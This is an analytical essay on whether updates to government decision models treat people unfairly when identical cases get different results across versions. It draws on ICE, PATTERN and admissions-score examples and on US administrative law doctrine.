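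The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores to 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants (73.2 percent). Chance determined which model's score officers saw for each applicant, and the officers did not know which model had produced it. Among the applicants whose scores differed, Lee and colleagues compared those whose officers saw the higher score with those whose officers saw the lower one.

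The university admitted about 4.4 percent of applicants shown with the higher score and 4.0 percent of those shown with the lower. The estimated effect was 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so chance could easily explain it. Larger gaps between the two scores did not produce consistently larger effects, and the result was similar among applicants who got a 9 or 10 from at least one model.

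This is good evidence that a score can change without changing decisions, but the experiment rules out only effects larger than about one percentage point. For an applicant with a 4 percent chance of admission, a one-point increase would raise that chance by a quarter.

The setting also differs from ICE's in ways that probably matter. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention. The score came with no recommendation to admit or refuse, and no applicant passed or failed because of it. Experienced officers read essays and recommendation letters and had broad discretion, whereas an ICE supervisor sees an explicit recommendation and has to justify departing from it. Lee and colleagues warn that officials with less expertise or discretion might respond differently. They also can't tell whether the admissions officers largely ignored the scores or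 used them but discounted small differences.

Evidence from the criminal courts is mixed. Lee and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which giving judges a pretrial risk score had little overall effect on their decisions. Hausman cites Albright's research on bail, which found that changing an algorithm's recommendations can substantially change decisions. An agency therefore can't rely on a study of other officials to establish whether a model change affected its own officials' decisions.

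An agency could run its own experiment while switching versions. For a few weeks, the software would compute both outputs for every case, randomly choose which one the official sees, and log both. Any difference in final decisions would come from the output that officials saw, because both groups would have the same mix of cases and management instructions. The agency could justify this only if it had no good reason to think either version worse. For ICE's 2017 update, the experiment would have meant choosing at random who could still be recommended for release.

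## Deciding whether the difference is unfair

A model update can change decisions for people with the same facts without treating any of them unfairly. Three invented pairs of disability claimants help to show when an update is unfair. The two people in each pair have identical files and are subject to the same law, but the agency changes model versions between their decisions. The agency approves claims that the model scores at 60 or more.

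| Pair | Earlier claim | Later claim | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | The agency refuses Ana | The agency approves Ben | The old version counted a month's wages twice. The agency found the error and fixed it. |
| Carla and Dev | Carla scores 61 and gets the benefit | Dev scores 58 and gets nothing | The agency retrained its model on newer data. Each version approves half of all claims and gets 80 percent of them right. |
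| Ella and Farid | The agency approves Ella | The agency refuses Farid | The supplier replaced the language model that reads medical records. The new one lists more weaknesses in each file, and approvals fall from 50 to 40 percent of claims. Nobody at the agency decided to be stricter. |

There are four main views on whether version effects are unfair. On the equal-treatment view, every version effect is unequal treatment, because the date a case is processed is no reason for a different result. On the improvement view, a better version justifies the difference, and an agency that repeats a known error to keep results uniform wrongs the later claimant. On the explanation view, the difference in results is acceptable in itself, but changing the standard without giving reasons is wrong. On the human-baseline view, a version effect is tolerable if it is smaller than the variation between human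 officials.

### Whether equal treatment adds anything

The equal-treatment view holds that an agency needs a reason to treat two people differently, and that the processing date isn't a reason if the facts and the law have stayed the same. The view is most persuasive for Carla and Dev, whose files were identical. If Dev asks why Carla got the benefit and he got nothing, the agency can answer that the new weights gave him 58 points. But they would have given Carla 58 too, so the only difference is that the agency reached his file later.

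In *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), the law professor Peter Westen argued that "treat like cases alike", the principle behind this view, means nothing without an outside standard for deciding which cases are alike, and that anyone who has that standard no longer needs the principle. For Ana, the standard is the disability rule, which entitled her to the benefit. The agency wronged her by misapplying the rule, and the wrong would have been just as great if Ben had never applied. Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, agrees that without a substantive test of likeness the maxim is "a largely useless tautology".

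*Is Equality a Totally Empty Idea?* replies that one counterexample is enough to refute a claim as absolute as Westen's. Another reply is that his reasoning would also make legal rules empty, since a rule decides nothing until someone settles which cases fall under it, and few people conclude that legal rules are empty.

Cases in which the law allows more than one result are a good place to look for a counterexample. Strauss (2002), in *Must Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, and Marmor (2004), in *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, both ask whether the maxim holds, and Marmor's answer depends on whether the reasons in a case settle its result. If they do, applying them correctly produces the same result in like cases, and nobody needs a separate principle of equality. But if any sentence from 8 to 12 years is proper for an armed robbery, one robber may get 10 years while another, whose crime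 was the same in every relevant way, gets 12. The second robber can't say that 12 years is too long, but he can ask why he got two years more. Requiring the judge to apply the law correctly doesn't help him, because both sentences are correct.

Westen therefore seems right about Ana and Ben, where the rule gives one answer. He is less convincing about Carla and Dev if their medical evidence falls in the vague area between "can work" and "can't work". Marmor illustrates this kind of vagueness with a teacher who exaggerates a struggling pupil's talents. At some point the exaggeration becomes dishonest, but nobody can say exactly when.

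Marmor finds two reasons for courts to treat such cases alike. Uniform decisions help reassure people that nobody is biased against them, and they protect people who have reasonably relied on earlier rulings. But uniformity also makes the law rigid. If judges may decide similar cases differently, they can learn from the results and respond to groups with different needs. The balance varies from one area of law to another, so Marmor leaves open whether courts must always treat such cases alike.

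These benefits of flexibility mostly disappear when a software update causes the difference. Nobody planned the change in Farid's case as an experiment, and Marmor himself notes that judicial experiments are pointless if nobody monitors their effects. The new model also doesn't adapt to different groups' needs, because it applies one standard to every claim after the switch. The case for consistency is therefore stronger between software versions than between judges.

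The equal-treatment view still needs a limit. If fairness required an agency to repeat its earlier decisions, an agency that had wrongly refused Ana a benefit would have to refuse Ben too, even though he is owed it. A more defensible principle is that if the agency decided the earlier case correctly, it should decide the later one the same way. A claimant who correctly receives 400 a month can still fairly object if another claimant who is owed the same amount receives 450. This principle never requires an agency to repeat a mistake, and the agency can restore equality between Ana and Ben by correcting Ana's decision.

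### When an improvement justifies the difference

On the improvement view, an agency owes each claimant a correct decision. A second wrongful refusal would harm Ben without helping Ana. Peters similarly argues in *Foolish Consistency* that consistency fails as a norm of equality in adjudication. The same reasoning applies when the error favored the claimant. If the old version had missed some of Ana's wages and approved her by mistake, Ben would have no right to a payment that the law doesn't give him.

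A correction like this is easy to defend because the agency knows which result was wrong. With most updates, it knows only that the new version is more accurate on average. Suppose that every claim has one right answer, approve or refuse. Whenever two versions disagree about a claim, exactly one of them is right. Claims on which they agree add nothing to the difference in accuracy, so

gain in accuracy = *d* × (*p*new − *p*old),

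where *d* is the share of claims on which the versions disagree, and *p*new and *p*old are the chances that each version is right about such a claim. If an update raises accuracy from 80 to 82 percent and changes 10 percent of results, the new version is right about 60 percent of the changed claims and the old version about 40 percent. If the same gain comes with changes to 20 percent of results, the figures are 55 and 45 percent. In that case, out of every 100 people whose results change, 45 go from a right result to a wrong one.

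Whether such a gain is worth the unequal treatment depends on how much equality matters. An argument from the theory of precedent, where it explains why courts may follow earlier rulings that they now think mistaken, can help here. Let *C* be the value of a correct decision, and *F* the extra value of treating a later claimant the same as an earlier one whose case the agency decided correctly. If the agency keeps the old result for the later claimant, the expected value is *p*old × (*C* + *F*). If it uses the new result, the expected value is *p*new × *C*, because when the new result is right, the earlier one was wrong and there was no correct treatment to match. The agency should therefore keep the old result if

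*p*old × (*C* + *F*) > *p*new × *C*.

For Dev, the two versions are equally accurate, so both chances are one half and any positive value of *F* favours the old result. If the new version is right about 60 percent of disputed claims, the old result is preferable only if *F* is more than half of *C*. Nobody can measure *F* against *C*, so the formula can't settle the second case. It does show that an equally accurate model brings no gain in accuracy to offset the unequal results it causes.

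There are two reasons to use the formula cautiously. It treats all disputed claims alike, whereas an agency may know the new version is better at judging a particular illness. It also assumes the agency leaves the earlier decision unchanged. If the agency corrects that decision, it can use the better version without treating the two claimants differently.

### The risk of freezing the law

Always preferring the old result would help keep outdated rules in place. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, warns that rules become harder to change once people translate them into algorithms. She writes about US common law courts, which already change the law slowly because judges follow precedent. She argues that algorithms would give rules "a new kind of permanency", and that courts that relied on them could let the law stagnate and lose legitimacy. A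 duty to avoid every version effect would strengthen this tendency, because an agency could comply by never updating its software.

The US Bureau of Prisons went on using PATTERN's faulty weights for more than a year after the Justice Department published the errors, but US immigration authorities revised their detention tool repeatedly. So software doesn't always keep policy from changing. In some agencies it may make policy easier to change, since setting a new cut point takes less work than writing a new regulation.

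Supporters of equal treatment can reply that they accept updates as long as the agency also corrects earlier decisions. This answers the objection in principle, but it makes each update more expensive. An agency that has to review thousands of old cases whenever it fixes a fault may put off the repair, leaving people who apply in the meantime exposed to the fault.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

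Pairs like Carla and Dev can arise whenever an agency retrains a model, because many formulas can be equally accurate overall. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) measured how much such formulas disagree about individuals. They studied RisCanvi, a tool Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to help decide on parole and prison conditions. Using records of past releases, they built 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. They tested the models on 1,881 people released in 2019, predicting who would commit a new crime within five years and return to prison for it.

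Two of Singh and Castillo's 78 models, picked at random, gave the same prediction for 91 percent of people. All 78 agreed about nearly 70 percent, and most of the people they disagreed about had scores close to the cut point. The models agreed this often even though they gave very different weights to the same facts. They mostly made mistakes about the same people. Without that overlap, agreement could have been much lower, since two models that are each wrong about 30 percent of people can disagree about as many as 60 percent.

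Other tools may produce more disagreement. Singh and Castillo note that earlier studies often found substantial disagreement, including on data from COMPAS, a US risk tool. They think their models may have agreed more because all had to meet extra conditions, such as never raising someone's risk score for making progress in rehabilitation. Disagreement also depends on the number of possible results. The two admissions models that Lee and colleagues tested disagreed far more often, but their scores had ten levels, while the prison models made a yes-or-no prediction.

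Disagreement between versions is concentrated near the cut point, where the evidence is weak in either direction, so neither result is a clear mistake. Every cut point also separates people who are almost the same, such as a claimant with 59 points and another with 60. An agency can defend that line by saying that it has to draw one somewhere and that it draws the same line for everyone. It can't defend different results for Carla and Dev this way, because their files are identical and either version would give them both the same score.

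Some would answer that an arbitrary decision doesn't always wrong the person it affects. A lender whose model rejects good borrowers because of a quirk in its data loses money, but it had no duty to applicants to run its business well. On this argument, the moral problem begins when many lenders use the same model, or models trained on the same data, and the same person can't get a loan anywhere. Such exclusion limits a person's life so much that it needs a justification, and a quirk in the data isn't one.

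A public benefits agency is in a different position because the law sets the criteria for whom it pays. It owes claimants a decision based on those criteria and can't treat a badly chosen model as a loss only to itself. The concern about widespread exclusion is also stronger, because a claimant rejected by the only benefits agency has nowhere else to apply.

An update can also upset the expectations of people an agency assesses repeatedly. Singh and Castillo warn that if a new model gives less weight to the things a prisoner can change, the prisoner's next score may not reflect their progress. The prisoner may have spent months on a course because the previous version gave credit for it. Marmor would count such an expectation only if it was reasonable, which would depend partly on what the prison had told prisoners about how their scores could fall.

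### When nobody can explain the change

The main premise of the explanation view is that a public agency owes people reasons for how it uses its power. The view accepts that standards change and that nobody has a right to a particular model version. It is most persuasive in the case of Ella and Farid. If the agency had openly decided to require stronger medical evidence, Farid might have thought the policy harsh, but he would have known what had changed and whom to hold responsible. Instead, a supplier changed its product, and the agency became stricter without anyone there considering whether it should.

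Marmor's discussion of bias supports this view. He accepts that a person who is treated worse than others for no visible reason may suspect prejudice, but he thinks detailed public reasons and a right of appeal generally dispel this suspicion better than strict uniformity does. A prejudiced judge can usually find a way to call two cases different. If Marmor is right, an agency that gives good reasons for an update doesn't have to match every earlier result.

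An explanation for unequal decisions can be true without justifying them. "We retrained the model" explains why Carla and Dev got different results, but it isn't a reason to refuse Dev. The agency might add that the old model would have become less accurate as its data aged. That is a sensible reason to retrain, and it may persuade Dev that the agency acted responsibly, but it doesn't show that his claim was weaker than Carla's.

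The explanation view therefore has to specify which reasons are good enough. If only a gain in accuracy counts, the view adds little to the improvement view except a duty to publish the gain. If a deliberate change of policy also counts, the view allows more differences, because an agency may lawfully choose a stricter standard that is no more accurate than the old one. An explanation doesn't make such a policy fair, but it gives people a stated reason they can challenge.

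Publishing the reason also has a practical use, even if one rejects the rest of the view. Unless the agency announces that it was counting wages twice, Ana can't know that her refusal was a mistake and may miss the chance to have it corrected.

### Comparing the software with human officials

Supporters of the human-baseline view point out that no system of adjudication treats everyone equally. If two immigration judges would disagree in about 22 of every 100 asylum cases, an update that changes a tool's results in 5 of every 100 seems a modest problem. Rejecting the tool over those changes could leave claimants with more arbitrary decisions than they would get with it.

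The argument is a good reason not to demand perfect consistency from software, but it works best if the software replaces the officials' judgment. If officials still make the final decisions, they will still disagree with one another, and differences between model versions may add to that inconsistency. To rely on the argument, an agency would have to measure total inconsistency with and without the tool.

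The two percentages also don't show whether the differences mostly favor one group of claimants. When an office assigns cases at random, every claimant has the same chance of getting a lenient official, even though outcomes differ. Farid had no such chance, because every claim after the switch went to the stricter model. The two versions could disagree on well under 22 percent of claims, with nearly all of those disagreements going against later claimants.

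People may also tolerate inconsistency between officials mainly because they can't get rid of it. A court can't make 50 judges think alike, and it would lose something valuable if it tried. An agency can do much more about a difference between two pieces of software.

### Why a change to the whole system is different

A harsh official affects only the people whose files that official handles. Suppose an official who decides 500 claims a year starts approving 40 percent instead of 50. About 50 fewer people a year get the benefit. If a model update has the same effect across an agency that decides 100,000 claims a year, 10,000 fewer people get it. Claimants and their lawyers also have less opportunity to notice the change, because no one at the agency still applies the old standard.

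Appeals are a poor way to correct such a change. An appeal normally concerns one file, and a refusal at 58 points when the threshold is 60 looks reasonable on its own. Dev would need Carla's file or the results of a paired re-run to show what happened, and he is unlikely to have either. Singh and Castillo observe that people in prison typically can't see the scoring rule and lack the resources to contest their scores. A fresh hearing may not help if the new decision-maker relies on the same version. A successful appeal also changes only one result, so the refusal still stands for people who don't appeal.

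An agency can find and reverse the effects of a model version change far more easily than it can correct human inconsistency. If it kept the necessary records, it can run the same cases through both versions and identify everyone whose result changed, whereas a judge can't decide a case again as if for the first time. An agency that can easily find these people has less excuse for leaving their cases alone.

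The human baseline is therefore a poor test of whether a version effect is fair. It is more useful for deciding how urgently to act, since an update that changes 1 result in 1,000 matters less than one that changes 1 in 10.

### What the views imply for the three pairs

| View | Ana and Ben | Carla and Dev | Ella and Farid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | The agency should approve Ben and correct Ana's refusal | Unfair to Dev | Unfair to Farid, unless Ella's approval was a mistake |
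| Improvement | The agency is right to approve Ben | No improvement justifies Dev's refusal | Fair only if the stricter results are more often correct |
| Explanation | Fair to Ben; the agency should also tell Ana about the error | Unfair unless the agency has a good reason to accept such differences | Unfair, because nobody chose or explained the stricter standard |
| Human baseline | Tolerable if the update changes few results | Tolerable if the update changes few results | Tolerable if the update changes fewer results than officials would disagree on |

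None of the views gives the agency a reason to refuse Ben. They differ more about what it owes Ana. On the equal-treatment view, continuing to refuse her is a second wrong, added to the original mistake, because the agency now pays someone with the same facts. The improvement view supports correcting the decision against her simply because it was wrong. On the human-baseline view, the agency might leave the decision uncorrected if such errors are rare, but that is hard to accept when the agency knows about the error and can find her file.

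In Carla and Dev's case, the agency's main defence is the human-baseline view. Neither version is more accurate, and a general reason for retraining doesn't explain why one of two identical claims should fail. Dev's complaint is weaker than Ana's if the law allows either result, because he can't say the agency denied him something he was clearly owed. But he can say that it approved an identical claim and had no reason to treat his differently, and that seems enough to make the difference unfair.

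The answer for Ella and Farid depends on whether the claims that the old model approved and the new model refused meet the legal test. The agency could ask experienced officials to review a sample of these claims without telling them what either version recommended. If the officials find that most don't meet the test, the old model approved too many claims and the update corrected the error. If they find that most do, the new model is wrongly denying people benefits. If the law would allow either result, the agency has adopted a stricter policy by accident, and someone with the authority to make policy should decide whether to keep it.

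## Testing the decisions against United States law

Showing that a version change was unfair may not be enough to win in court. The main way to challenge a US federal agency's decision is under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), under which courts set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or contrary to law. State agencies are governed by their own states' procedure acts. The Constitution's guarantee of due process applies to both federal and state agencies.

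### Getting a court to review the change

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts review only "final agency action". Judge Hellerstein sets out the Supreme Court's two conditions for this in *Velesaca v. Wolf* (2020), a case about immigration detention in New York. The action must complete the agency's decision-making, and it must determine someone's rights or obligations or have legal consequences. A refusal of benefits normally meets both conditions once the claimant has used the agency's own appeals. A risk score that an official may ignore doesn't clearly meet either condition, and neither does installing new software.

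A challenger can therefore contest the decision in their own case, and make the agency defend the score as one of its reasons, or contest the update as a policy. A successful challenge to the policy could help everyone it affected, but the challenger has to show that the agency adopted a policy. In *Velesaca*, the government objected that the detainees couldn't point to a regulation, letter or memorandum. Judge Hellerstein replied that a court can infer a final policy from what an agency does, without written evidence. That reasoning would also help someone challenging an update that the agency never documented.

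Challenging the policy may be the only option where Congress has barred review of individual decisions. For federal prisoners, for example, section 3625 of title 18 of the US Code says that the APA's provisions on judicial review don't apply to any "determination, decision, or order" under sections 3621 to 3626, which govern imprisonment.

In *Conley v. Healy* (2025), Grimes, a magistrate judge advising the district judge, applied that bar to PATTERN, the federal prison risk score. The Bureau of Prisons had counted Franklin Conley's firearm and extortion offences as violent and rated him at high risk, so he couldn't use the 700 days of time credits he had earned. Conley argued that section 3625 didn't apply because Congress had created the risk assessment system in a different part of the code, sections 3631 to 3635. Grimes disagreed, reasoning that the Bureau had made its decision under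 sections 3621 and 3624, which put the system into effect, so a court couldn't review the decision under the APA. The U.S. District Court in Oregon reached the same conclusion about another prisoner's score in 2025 and cited similar rulings from Washington and California.

A challenge to a whole version of PATTERN would instead concern the Attorney General's decision to approve the weights and cut points for everyone. The Attorney General arguably made that decision under the sections that Conley named, which the bar doesn't cover. Some judges have distinguished between the two kinds of claim. In *White v. Birkholtz* (2025), Simon read a prisoner's petition as raising more than a dispute over one calculation. In *Delorenzo v. Nunley* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia held that it could consider a prisoner's claim that defects in PATTERN made a low score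 impossible for him, even though he wasn't yet due for release. Neither case means that such a claim will succeed.

The claim also has to identify a defect. In *Gatson v. Carter* (2025), a prisoner accepted that he was high risk but objected to the system in general, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland dismissed his petition. A prisoner whose risk category rose on the day the Bureau changed versions would have a more specific complaint.

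Conley and Gatson both used habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful custody. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) has agreed to decide whether prisoners can use it to seek an earlier transfer to a halfway house or home confinement based on time credits. NACDL and NAFD (2026), two associations of defence lawyers, argue in a brief to the court that they can. If the court disagrees, prisoners may have great difficulty getting anyone outside the Bureau to review a version effect, because section 3625 already limits challenges under the APA.

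The best target for a legal challenge also depends on the kind of update. Ana, whose claim the agency refused because it had counted her wages twice, can challenge her refusal as a misapplication of the rule. Dev, who was refused after a routine retraining, and Farid, who was refused after the supplier replaced the model, can also challenge their own refusals, but they need evidence about other people's cases. Farid may find no agency decision to change models, but the agency still acted when it refused him, and it can't pass responsibility for that refusal to its supplier. When an agency deliberately changes policy through its software, the policy itself is the best target.

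### Asking why a like case came out differently

Once in court, Dev could begin with the rule in *Westar Energy v. FERC* (2007), where the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, held that an agency must treat like cases alike. If it makes an exception for one party, it must either make the same exception for others in that position or identify a relevant difference.

Dev could put Carla's file next to his and ask the agency how they differ. Since the files are identical, the agency could only say that its standard had changed between the two decisions, and it would then have to justify the change. *Westar* is therefore more likely to get Dev an explanation than a benefit. If the agency can't explain the change, the court will usually send the case back for a new decision, which Dev may still lose.

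The rule works less well in a benefits programme than in a field such as energy regulation, where a few commissioners sign each order. A benefits agency makes many thousands of decisions through junior staff, and courts have often declined to hold agencies to staff decisions that the leadership never reviewed. Dev can reduce this problem by comparing versions instead of individual decisions, because the agency chose to use both versions. Running a thousand files through both versions would give better evidence than Carla's file alone, because a language model's output varies randomly and a single pair of files proves very little.

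The rule doesn't require an agency to repeat mistakes. If a new version corrects an error, the agency can refuse a benefit to someone the old version would have wrongly approved, because the error is the relevant difference between the cases. Farid is in much the same position as Dev, unless the agency can show that the old model approved people who didn't meet the legal test.

*Love v. Bureau of Prisons* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) involves something close to a comparison of two versions. Artavious Love relies on the APA and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection to challenge how the Bureau scores the criminal histories of people convicted under the District's local code. That system counts many offences that the federal sentencing guidelines leave out, so these prisoners generally score higher and go to higher-security prisons more often. However,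 the two scoring systems operate at the same time, so the case doesn't raise the question of whether an agency may replace one with the other.

### Whether an update is a change of position

Under the change-in-position doctrine, an agency may change its policy if it shows that it knows it is changing position and has good reasons for the new policy. The Supreme Court set out these requirements in *FCC v. Fox* (2009), which upheld a stricter policy on swearing in broadcasts. The agency doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one, but it must explain the change more fully if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

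The court applied these requirements strictly in two later cases. In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), it refused to defer to the Labor Department, which had reversed a decades-old position on overtime pay at car dealerships with almost no explanation. In *DHS v. Regents* (2020), it set aside the Department of Homeland Security's decision to end DACA, a programme that shields people from deportation if they were brought to the country as children. The department had not considered how those people had relied on the programme. The court also refused to consider reasons that the department gave only later.

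This limit on late reasons could matter a lot after a software update. Suppose the agency learns from Farid's lawsuit that its new model has cut approvals from 50 to 40 percent, then studies the refused claims and concludes that the stricter results are right. It couldn't use that study to defend its earlier refusals, but it could decide the cases again and give the study as its reason.

*FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025) makes the doctrine harder to use. Makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids claimed that the Food and Drug Administration had told them to provide one kind of evidence and then refused their applications for lacking another. The Supreme Court first asked whether the agency had changed an existing policy, and found that most of its actions were consistent with its earlier guidance. A court asks whether the agency was aware of a change and had good reasons for it only after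 finding that there was one.

It is unclear whether any court has decided if an unnoticed model update counts as such a change. None of the PATTERN rulings above depended on a difference between two versions.

An agency could argue that a model update doesn't count as a change in its position. A position is something officials hold, and no official held one about how many weaknesses a language model should find in a medical file. The disability rule was the same before and after the update. The agency might add that models need frequent maintenance, and that it could never keep up if it had to justify each retraining as a new policy. It would also argue that requiring it to show awareness of a change makes little sense when nobody knew of the change.

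Farid's lawyer could answer that a court should consider how the agency decides cases as well as its published rules. Hellerstein cites an earlier New York ruling that the duty to explain also covers practices a court infers from an agency's conduct. On that view, approving half of a certain group of claims is a practice, even if no one wrote it down. An agency that doesn't know its standard has changed has also failed to show awareness of the change. If ignorance were a defence, agencies would do better in court by not testing their updates.

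The lawyer's argument seems stronger where a paired re-run shows a large shift in one direction, as in Farid's case, because a ten-point fall in approvals is hard to describe as maintenance. The argument is weaker for Dev, because the agency approves as many claims as before and neither version is more accurate. A court could reasonably find that the agency's position was to approve claims above a certain estimated likelihood of disability, and that it had only updated the estimates. Dev would then have to rely on *Westar*.

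| Kind of update | Has the agency changed its position? | What it would have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting an error | Usually not, because the rule is the same; possibly, if the agency had defended the old calculation | How the old version misapplied the rule |
| Recalibrating a sound model | Doubtful if each category still means the same thing | Why it needed new estimates, and how it chose the new cut points |
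| Changing policy through software | Yes | Its reasons for the new policy, and how it weighed people's reliance on the old one |
| Replacing the supplier's model | Arguable, and more likely if results shift in one direction | Why it accepts the new results |

Changing cut points shows how recalibration can become a change of position. Duke law professor Brandon Garrett, quoted in the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Altering the PATTERN*, says that "if you change the cut points, you've effectively changed the instrument." That is true of PATTERN version 1.3, because the Attorney General set new cut points to let more people use their credits.

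The Justice Department handled that change fairly well by the standard of *Fox*. It disclosed the errors in the old version, as the National Institute of Justice recounts, and later published its reasons for the new cut points. Its treatment of reliance is more doubtful, because its published account doesn't discuss prisoners who may have planned around a low-risk category they lost under the new weights. First-time applicants such as Dev have a weaker claim to reliance, because they never had a result under the old version and probably didn't know it existed.

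### The New York detention case

In *Velesaca*, a court dealt with an agency that denied having changed anything. The two plaintiffs, suing for everyone in their position, argued that the New York office of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had secretly stopped releasing people in mid-2017, around the time ICE removed the release recommendation from its risk tool. They relied on the APA, due process, a disability discrimination statute and the *Accardi* doctrine, which requires agencies to follow their own regulations. ICE agreed that its regulations required individual decisions. It denied having a blanket detention policy rather than defending one, so the deciding question was whether the policy existed.

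Hellerstein found the answer in Hausman's analysis of ICE's own data. The New York office released or set bond for about 29 percent of the people it arrested up to 5 June 2017, and for fewer than 2 percent afterwards. ICE replied that most of the people it arrested had criminal convictions or pending charges, as in 2,108 of its 2,477 arrests in fiscal year 2019. Hellerstein pointed out that ICE had not claimed this share rose sharply around 2017, so the share couldn't explain a sudden drop in releases.

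On 31 March 2020, he granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a court makes before deciding a case. He found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that the policy existed, and therefore likely to win under the APA and the *Accardi* doctrine. In his written opinion, which followed in May, he did not rule on the due process claim. He refused relief under the disability statute because he had no evidence that ICE was ignoring disabilities.

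The software had only a small part in this reasoning. Hellerstein observed that ICE seemed to have modified the tool so that it recommended release less often, but he saw no need to determine exactly when ICE's practice changed. His order barred the New York office from applying any practice stricter than those it used before 6 June 2017. That restored the earlier standard for officers' decisions but did not expressly require ICE to put the release recommendation back into the tool. The ruling is therefore better authority for challenging a shift in decisions than a version change itself.

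The same order would be harder to get today. Immigration law bars lower courts from issuing class-wide injunctions against the operation of the detention provisions, but Hellerstein reasoned that he could still order ICE to follow the law. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Garland v. Aleman Gonzalez* (2022).

By then the parties had settled. The March 2022 settlement, the Bronx Times reported, requires ICE to consider release in every case, take disabilities and other vulnerabilities into account, and consider what a person can afford when it sets a bond. Officers must document each assessment and receive training, and the plaintiffs' lawyers receive regular reports. The terms in the article don't include a change to the risk tool.

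The lawyers could use the reports to check whether ICE was complying. In March 2025, they asked the court to enforce the settlement, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. They alleged that between January 2024 and February 2025 the New York office had released one person and offered bond to nobody, a detention rate of 99.8 percent. If those figures are right, requiring ICE to consider release and fill in a form led to almost no releases. But requiring it to keep reporting revealed the pattern, which an order to restore the old software might not have done.

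### Whether an agency must test a new version

An agency that never compared the two model versions may have acted arbitrarily for that reason alone. Ho and colleagues argue that adopting AI without evaluating it is likely to be arbitrary. Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how they support its choice. Without testing the system, the agency can't know its error rate or whether some groups fare worse, so it can't show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

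They concede that courts hesitate to order agencies to conduct studies, because the Supreme Court has barred judges from adding to the procedures Congress requires. Courts are more willing to fault an agency for ignoring a study that already exists. This gives agencies an incentive not to test version changes, since an agency that runs the same files through both versions and ignores the results is in more legal danger than one that never compares them. A duty to evaluate would remove that incentive.

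Another objection is that agencies rarely test their human staff this way, so a duty that covers only software might discourage them from replacing a worse system. Ho and colleagues agree that this is a problem. They would match the amount of testing to the stakes, rely more on continuous monitoring than on long studies before launch, and exempt small pilots with good safeguards.

Their argument is mainly about adopting AI, but it applies easily to updates, since tests of one version are poor evidence about the next. They note that the Office of Management and Budget's procurement memorandum already encourages agencies to make vendors return to the previous version if a new one fails to meet performance standards. That would catch a clearly worse version, but not the one that refused Dev, which is exactly as accurate as its predecessor. To help him, the duty would have to include a paired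 re-run.

*Machine Rulemaking*, a 2025 student Note in the Harvard Law Review, is more doubtful about what courts can achieve under existing law. It concludes that an agency adopting a rule that relies on machine learning can probably satisfy the arbitrariness test by describing how it designed, trained and tested the model. But a carefully designed model can still go wrong later. In the Note's invented example, a Social Security model starts delaying only the claims of people named Daniel. Courts would miss this fault because they normally judge a rule on the record from when the agency adopted it.

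The Note proposes annual reports on error rates and strange results, and a right to challenge an agency's decision to keep using a model. People can already petition an agency to repeal a rule and sue if it refuses, but courts defer heavily to such refusals. The Note deals with rules, not individual decisions, and focuses mainly on models that change gradually. A new release is easier to challenge because it has a date, so a court can compare results from before and after it.

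Agencies might also claim the special deference that courts give to predictions at the frontiers of science. The Note argues that this deference shouldn't extend to every use of machine learning. For example, if a model reads the date of a claimant's last doctor's appointment from a file, there is a right answer that anyone can check. It is also possible to check whether two versions decide the same files differently. Judges therefore don't need to defer to the agency on how many results changed, even if they may have to defer on which version predicts better.

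Courts set aside agency decisions based on factors that Congress did not intend the agency to consider. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) takes the strictest view, arguing that an agency can't know which factors a model used, particularly when a vendor trained it on internet material that includes racist remarks. This would be a serious problem for an agency whose supplier replaces one language model with another, because the new model could use a factor that the old one didn't.

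Taken literally, though, the argument would rule out nearly every commercial language model, and it understates what testing can reveal. An agency can change only the applicant's name or race in a set of files, run the files through both versions of the model and see whether the recommendations change. Finding no change wouldn't prove that the model never uses race, but it would give a court evidence to assess.

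### Whether the update needed public notice

If an update in effect makes a new rule, the agency may have had to publish a proposal and invite comments first. The APA exempts interpretive rules, general statements of policy and rules about an agency's own procedure from this requirement. Conley also argued that the Bureau had to give notice and take comments. Grimes agreed that section 3625 did not bar this argument, because the section does not exclude the APA's notice-and-comment provision. But the argument failed because courts have almost uniformly treated the Bureau's internal "program statements" as guidance that needs no public notice. The Bureau might argue that a change to PATTERN's weights is also guidance of this kind.

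Courts treat a policy that an agency calls guidance as binding if it is binding in practice, and they have counted exceptions to find out. Hellerstein cites a 1994 case in which the Federal Communications Commission had used a schedule of fines in more than 300 cases and claimed to have departed from it in only 8. In a 1988 case, there were 4 exceptions in 100. The court treated the policy as binding in both cases. By the same reasoning, override logs are important evidence of whether an advisory tool is binding in practice. Before the 2017 update, ICE officers almost never overrode recommendations to detain but overrode most recommendations to release, so a challenger could argue that only the recommendations to detain were binding.

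In *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, Talbert (2026) applies this idea to the Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). Examiners must use eCAT when they first decide a disability claim. It leads them through the five steps of the disability regulation and produces the written explanation that judges later read. With version 9.0, the agency stopped examiners from "inadvertently" using its vocational rule 204.00 to direct a decision. It made this change without amending the regulation.

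Talbert, a data scientist, treats this as a change in how the regulation works. But the word "inadvertently" suggests that examiners may never have been supposed to decide claims directly under that rule. If so, the update enforced existing law and needed no public notice. If the regulation did allow it, the agency removed a lawful way of deciding a claim. Someone would have to compare the regulation with the software to know which is right. A court reading only the written explanation would not see that an option was missing, and might not ask about it.

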